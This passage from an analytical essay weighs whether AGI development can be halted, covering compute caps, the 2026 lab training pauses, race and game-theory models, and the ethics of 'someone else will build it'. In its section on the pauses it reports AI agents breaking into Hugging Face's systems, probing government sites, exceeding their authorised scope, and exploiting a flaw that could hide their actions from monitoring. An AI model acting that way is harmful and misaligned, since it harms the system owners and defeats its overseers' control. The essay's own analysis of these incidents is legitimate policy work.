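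The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Scher looks at how quickly developers can match what a leading laboratory has already done. That is often easier than doing it first, since they can copy the laboratory's methods and train on its models' answers. Under a worldwide cap, there would be no leading laboratory to copy. A rate as high as 60-fold also couldn't last long, because after five years at that rate a phone could do a training run that now takes a data centre.

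The lowest figure matters most for the treaty. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested important innovations one at a time on small models. These innovations and others in the literature accounted for less than a 100-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, while Ho and colleagues' work implies a 22,000-fold gain. Much of the rest came from changes that help large models far more than small ones, above all the switch to transformers. If that pattern continues, developers restricted to small models would gain much less from new ideas, and a cap would stay effective for longer than the usual threefold figure suggests.

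The draft treaty would also restrict research on more efficient training. If this reduced the yearly efficiency gain to 1.3-fold, the 10,000-fold gap would take about 35 years to close instead of eight. But research is much harder to monitor than chips, because a researcher can develop a new algorithm on a laptop and explain it in an email. The best hope for the restriction is that ideas nobody has tested at scale often turn out not to work, and large tests need chips, which inspectors can count.

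Governments could instead keep lowering the cap. To offset a threefold yearly gain, they would have to cut it 243-fold in five years, to about 4 × 10²¹ operations. A single H100 could perform that many in four months, so inspectors would have to monitor individual chips as well as data centres.

A cap could prevent AGI forever only if no method can create AGI within it. The brain again offers a rough guide. In a 2020 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated that matching the brain's performance takes between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second, with 10¹⁵ probably enough. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so a person's first thirty years correspond to between 10²² and 10²⁶ operations. The proposed cap of 10²⁴ is in the middle of that range. The calculation ignores how evolution prepared the brain for learning before birth, so it can't show that AGI would fit under the cap. But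 it does mean that nobody can count on AGI needing more operations than the cap allows.

This suggests that a well-enforced cap could delay AGI by between a few years and several decades, which could matter a great deal to anyone who thinks AGI is dangerous. Such a delay would show that people can affect when AGI is built, but it would refute the conjecture only if it could be extended indefinitely.

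### The pauses of 2026

Meanwhile, AI systems have improved very quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time. This rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute put the doubling time at about four months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that people can solve without instructions, the best score rose from under 1% in March to 62.7% in September, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test.

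These results make it more plausible that AGI will come soon, and perhaps through methods like today's. But METR's tasks are mostly in software and have clearer goals than most jobs. The results matter less for whether AGI will come eventually, since the conjecture would be no less likely to be true if progress had been ten times slower.

The fast progress also led several developers to pause some of their training and then resume it. During a test in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (August 2026) that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI itself said in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it paused one kind of training for two weeks and resumed its largest planned run on 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security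 efforts* (August 2026) that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that OpenAI paused training in September, for the second time in three months. The company promised not to resume until it was confident in new safeguards, and it expected to need further pauses as the technology developed, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

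The second pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, and training resumed on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company did not announce this until 23 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments. They found several previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data-compression program. A day before the announcement, METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, disclosed further weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked this.

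In each case OpenAI delayed its work rather than refusing to do it. It set conditions for resuming, judged that it had met them, and resumed. The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. If abilities double every four months, a complete halt of that length would have lost about a fifth of one doubling, and other progress continued during the pauses. The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra is even weaker evidence of refusal, because the model exists and, on the conjecture's terms, OpenAI already has its capabilities, even if nobody outside the company ever uses it.

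The pauses count against the claim that developers can never stop. Although no law required it, two leading companies interrupted valuable work while their rivals continued. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed more lasting measures: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and seeking global cooperation. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down. But pacing, too, delays development without ending it. Amodei wants AI to advance more carefully, and Anthropic continues to build more capable models.

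A lasting refusal to build AGI would probably need the United States and China, which have most of the leading developers. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the American government announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold regular talks, with the next exchange due by November. Trump said the next day that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The channel doesn't limit training runs, but if the two governments wanted to enforce a cap on computing, they would need a similar way to raise suspected violations.

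## The argument that someone else will build it anyway

People who thought AGI might be disastrous founded several of the companies that are now trying to build it. They reasoned in part that somebody else would build it anyway and might do it worse.

### What developers have said

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would give the technology to the world through a nonprofit (Internal Tech Emails, *Elon Musk and OpenAI*). That December Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI.

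Google had bought the AI company DeepMind the year before. According to Tom's Hardware, Musk wrote in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be "really bad news" if it won. Fortune (2024) reports that he later tried to make OpenAI part of his car company, Tesla, which he thought had a small but nonzero chance of becoming a counterweight to Google. In 2023 he founded xAI to compete with OpenAI. Hagy (2023) wrote that Musk and Altman were racing each other to build a safe version of AI because they agreed that AI could wipe out humanity.

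Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) justifies building advanced AI mainly as a way to do safety research. It argues that safety researchers need access to the most capable models because some serious safety problems may appear only in systems close to human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic admits that this research could speed up dangerous technology, but warns against so much caution that the most careful researchers work only with systems "far behind the frontier". That warning assumes that other developers will advance the frontier anyway.

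Dario Amodei has since made the assumption explicit, telling ChinaTalk it was "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down. In January 2026, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable". The next month, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Presumably Anthropic thought that pausing without such a lead would only let a less careful rival take over.

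By September Amodei wanted developers to slow down, but his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) still held that refusing to build AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to "authoritarian powers". Anthropic took only the first of his three proposed steps on its own, admitting outside evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that this lets outsiders check what Anthropic does but doesn't slow the company down, and that any real slowing in his plan depends on others.

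According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk endorsed the essay, as Altman had, but said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Governments were less receptive. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", while the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, saw the proposal as an attempt to hold China back.

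On 30 November Anthropic did slow down alone, but only slightly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) again called a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, but announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees to safety work. Smaller experiments continued, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026). If AI abilities double every four months, six weeks is about a third of a doubling period.

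Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one. It accepts that something was probably delayed, because the company also mentioned a delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

Over these eleven years the rival that developers feared changed from Google to OpenAI to China, but the reasoning stayed much the same.

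### Four premises

Written out in full, the argument for joining needs four premises.

1. If we don't build AGI, another developer will.
2. That developer will build it about as soon as we would have.
3. The results will be worse than if we had built it.
4. Our taking part will not itself make things worse, for example by making everyone hurry.

The completion conjecture supports at most the claim that someone will build AGI eventually, and only if development continues and AGI counts as an important basic capability. It therefore supports the first premise weakly and the others not at all. Even if the conjecture is true, a developer who stays out might be leaving AGI to a company that does not exist yet, in a century when people understand AI much better.

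In his email, Altman moved quickly from the claim that nobody can stop humanity from developing AI to the claim that it matters who develops it first. The first claim is about the long run, but who comes first matters only if somebody is likely to succeed fairly soon. He did not ask whether a second well-funded laboratory would make Google hurry.

The first two premises are much more plausible now than they were in 2015. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI and Google would still be training new models. But the premises have become more plausible partly because people acted on the argument. Drago thinks choices such as founding OpenAI brought AGI decades closer. If he is right, the founders helped create the race that later developers gave as their reason for joining. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling. The belief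 that nobody can slow AI down can also be self-fulfilling.

The third premise can mean that a rival is more likely to lose control of its AI, or that the rival would use a working AI badly. Musk's worry about DeepMind was largely the second, and Amodei has both worries. Reducing one risk can increase the other. For example, a company that rushes to keep AI away from a dictator makes tyranny less likely but an accident more likely.

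Developers are also poor judges of whether they are safer than their rivals. OpenAI's founders thought they would be safer than Google, and Musk later thought xAI would be safer than OpenAI. Both beliefs could be correct, but only if each new company was safer than the one before it.

### When joining lowers the risk

Suppose that without us there is a 20% risk that AGI causes a catastrophe. If we join, we win a third of the time, and our AI carries a risk of only 10%. The average risk is then (10 + 20 + 20)/3, or about 16.7%. But our entry makes the race more intense and adds *x* percentage points to everyone's risk. Joining helps only if *x* is below about 3.3. More generally, it helps only if

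*p(r − s) > x,*

where *p* is our chance of winning, *r* is the others' risk and *s* is ours.

| Situation | Average risk before adding *x* | Joining helps if *x* is below |
|---|---|---|
| We win a third of the time, at 10% risk | 16.7% | 3.3 points |
| Our true risk is 15% | 18.3% | 1.7 points |
| We win only a tenth of the time | 19% | 1 point |
| Rivals copy our methods and cut their risk to 18% | 15.3% | 4.7 points |

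The second premise matters too. If each year of preparation removes 5% of the remaining risk, and our entry brings AGI forward by two years, the average risk rises from 16.7% to about 18.5%, which cancels more than half of the benefit. Amodei seems to think time is worth more than this, since he believes even an extra year or two now could "greatly reduce the risk". If two years halved the risk, losing them would double the average risk from 16.7% to 33%, and joining would be a serious mistake.

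Amodei could reply that the years lost early on were worth little. In his September essay, he argues that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, and he compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable defence of speeding up AI development early on, but not of speeding it up now.

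Every company can make the same argument. Suppose four companies enter in turn, each adding three percentage points to everyone's risk. Each expects to be ten points safer than the rest and to win a third of the time, so it expects its entry to reduce the risk by about 0.3 points. If all four are wrong about being safer, the risk rises from 20% to 32%.

### A model of the race

Nobody knows how large *x* is, but Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) how competition can produce it. In their model, each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's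 safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows that the leader is 0.4 ahead, and *e* is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the second team could win by choosing just under 0.4. That would give it almost a 40% chance of safe success, whereas losing is worth nothing to it. The leader therefore has to cut its own safety to 0.4, at which point the second team could win only by taking no precautions at all. In general, a leader who is ahead by Δ chooses

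*safety = Δ/e,*

or full safety if Δ is larger than *e*. With *e* at 0.5, the same leader could afford a safety level of 0.8.

The table gives the risk of disaster that follows from the model when capabilities range from 0 to 2 and *e* is 1.

| What each team knows | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 50% | 67% |
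| Every team's capability | 42% | 53% | 67% |

More teams usually mean smaller leads, and so fewer precautions. More surprisingly, information about where teams stand makes things worse. A team that does not know its position may be far ahead, in which case cutting corners would risk a disaster for no benefit. A team that knows it is weak has less to lose by taking that risk, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind could lose its lead by being careful.

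Both results have exceptions. If capabilities range only from 0 to 1 and *e* is 0.5, two teams that know only their own capability face a 56% risk, compared with 42% if they also know each other's. An extra team can also lower the risk when enmity is low, because the best of three teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two and can take more safety precautions without falling behind. With *e* at 0.1, capabilities from 0 to 1 and each team knowing only its own, a third team lowers the risk from 39% to 37.5%.

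In the table, a third team adds 11 points when everyone knows everything, more than three times what the earlier example allowed. This figure assumes that developers consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster, which few would, so it isn't an estimate of the real *x*. But it shows that *x* depends heavily on how developers feel about each other, so a company that describes its rivals as villains may increase the risk it joined the race to reduce. The warning about information applies to information about capabilities, not to outside evaluators' reports on a company's precautions, which rivals would need in order to trust an agreement.

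### Prisoner's dilemma or coordination game

Developers often describe their situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Katja Grace doubts that this model fits AI. In a 2023 article in *Time*, she compared developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. They could all get across by stepping carefully, but if the ice breaks, they all fall in. Somebody might still sprint for fear that a clumsier person will sprint first.

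The right model depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose two developers each value getting AGI first at 100, the other getting it first at 40, and a catastrophe at 0. If both race or both hold back, each has an even chance of being first, which is worth 70 on average, barring catastrophe. Holding back together is safe, but if either races, there is some risk of catastrophe.

| What happens | Value to you if racing carries a 10% risk | If it carries a 50% risk |
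|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 70 | 70 |
| You race and the other holds back | 90 | 50 |
| You hold back and the other races | 36 | 20 |
| Both race | 63 | 35 |

At a 10% risk, racing is better for you whatever the other side does, but if you both race, you each get 63 instead of the 70 you would get if you both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Above a 30% risk, it becomes a coordination game. At 50%, for example, you do best by matching the other side's choice.

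Preventing a race in a prisoner's dilemma usually takes an agreement with penalties, because each side would gain by cheating. In the coordination game, neither side would gain by racing if it trusted the other to hold back, so reassurance may be enough. At a 50% risk, holding back is the better choice if you think there is at least a 43% chance that the other side will too. Someone who is sure that others will build it anyway will race, which gives the others a reason to do the same.

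It can also make sense to stay out of a race that somebody else is certain to run. If your joining would raise the risk from 50% to more than about 71%, you would do better to let the other racer win.

The two sides may also disagree about the risk. If you think it is 50% and your rival thinks it is 10%, your rival will race whatever you do, so you should race too. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute with a similar case, where the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. In that model, the laggard stops if it comes to think a catastrophe would be worse, but not if it has fewer chips. The article therefore criticises Amodei for spending three paragraphs on restricting China's chips and one sentence on sharing incident information with Beijing.

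The criticism is fair within the model, but limits on chips also give people more time if persuasion fails. Verification is a harder problem for Amodei's plan. He compares a limit on how fast AI may improve itself to the SALT treaties, which limited nuclear missiles. The article points out that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions.

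### Is it an excuse that someone else would have done it?

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined excuses of this kind in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He imagined 100 bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The next week they empty the bowls again, but each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can claim to have harmed nobody, yet the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover argued that we should count each bandit's share of the harm even if it is too small to notice.

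That answers an engineer who thinks her contribution is too small to matter, but not one who says somebody else would do the same work if she left. If only results count, hers is a good excuse when the replacement is certain and just as capable, but often neither is true. If there is a 10% chance that nobody would fill her job, her choice decides, on average, a tenth of what the job achieves, which could be a great deal. Drago argues that AI companies have far more money than talented researchers, so researchers are unusually hard to replace. He uses the term "technocalvinism" for the belief that technology is predestined and that those who build it are therefore blameless.

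Others deny that only results count. In a 1973 essay, Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist who could get a job developing chemical and biological weapons. George hates the work, but if he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job and do more harm. Williams thought George could reasonably refuse, because people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, rather than for what others do. A safety-minded AI developer faces a very similar dilemma, except that the developer might also produce great benefits. On Williams's view, a person may refuse even when all four premises are true, but refusing could lead to a worse outcome for everybody else.

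Derek Parfit gave another reason in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference to whether he died, but they did something wrong. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. If several companies would each build a dangerous AI even if the others didn't, the others' willingness to build it doesn't excuse any of them. They ought to look for a way to stop together, but it is less clear what one of them should do if the others refuse.

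### Races that rested on a mistake

The first two premises are claims about what rivals are doing, and people have been badly wrong about this before. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would get an atomic bomb first. In 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to be used in the war and gave up its leading role in the research. American investigators learned from papers they captured in Strasbourg in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project soon afterwards, but nearly everyone else stayed, and they tested the first bomb two months after Germany surrendered.

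This does not refute the claim that somebody would have built an atomic bomb eventually. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949, but it used information from spies inside the American project, so the American work helped the Soviets build theirs sooner.

In the late 1950s many American officials believed in a "missile gap", and some forecasts gave the Soviet Union hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. By September 1961 satellite photographs had led American intelligence to cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and historians now think about four were operational. The United States was ahead, but it still later deployed more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles.

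There has also been a mistaken race in AI. In 1982 Japan began a ten-year "Fifth Generation" project to build computers that could reason. The American defence research agency DARPA responded the next year with the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which it spent about $1 billion. Japan's project ended in 1992 without reaching its most ambitious goals. DARPA dropped its attempt to build "machines that think" at about the same time, and Maas includes that attempt in his list of abandoned technologies for Verfassungsblog.

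In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence might be a similar mistake. He found little evidence that the Chinese government was trying to win such a race rather than spread useful AI through its economy, and warned that American rhetoric could create the race it described. Some Chinese companies, such as DeepSeek, do say they are aiming for AGI. Beijing could turn their ambitions into a national programme, and it has more reason to do so when an American president says that whoever wins AI wins.

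People can also make the opposite mistake and assume that a rival has stopped when it is secretly carrying on, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. These cases are too few to show how often fears about rivals are justified, but they show that frightened participants are unreliable judges of what their rivals are doing and tend to carry on after the fear turns out to be wrong. Anyone who joins a race because of a rival should therefore say in advance what evidence about the rival would make them quit.

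### The best case for taking part

The most persuasive defence of a safety-minded developer is that it can change what its rivals do. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and claims those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In the table above, this is the case where rivals copy our methods, and it allowed the largest *x*.

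The best evidence that Anthropic can influence other developers is the response to its promise to admit outside evaluators. OpenAI made the same promise almost immediately, and according to Amodei, six companies advocated similar steps in the accord they signed at the White House in late September. An academic who proposed the same thing would probably not have had this effect. But OpenAI had its own reasons to agree, since its agents had attacked Hugging Face only two months earlier. Admitting evaluators is also a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down.

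A company that builds frontier models can give its safety researchers early access to them, and recent models have misbehaved in ways that Anthropic expected in 2023 to see only in more capable systems. But researchers outside a company can also study its models. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack without building a frontier model. If evaluators get the access that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised, safety research will be a weaker reason to build frontier models.

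A leading developer also has more influence on policy. Amodei now wants laws that would limit the pace of AI development at every American company, and legislators may listen to him because the limits could hurt his own company too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, considers that possible loss a poor reason to trust him with so much power. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic is currently winning that race. He also doubts that the industry should regulate itself.

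All these benefits depend on the company staying careful as it grows. Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, complains that *Core views* doesn't cover incentives, although the founders, funders and employees all stand to gain by going faster, and doesn't explain why other laboratories would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and deployed Claude only after others had narrowed the gap. Three and a half years later it was one of the two leading developers. But it can still hold back. Amodei says the company kept its Mythos model from general release from February to June 2026 and probably lost much of a several-month lead.

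Amodei admits that there is a "real tension" in the strategy, because a company has more influence on its rivals when it is ahead, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic draws others into both the race for safety and the race for superintelligence. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even the best current safety practices are far from adequate. He also notes Amodei's concession that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. If so, the case for taking part is considerably stronger than the case for trying to win, because a safety-minded developer could stay slightly behind the leader, keep much of its influence and add less to everyone's risk.
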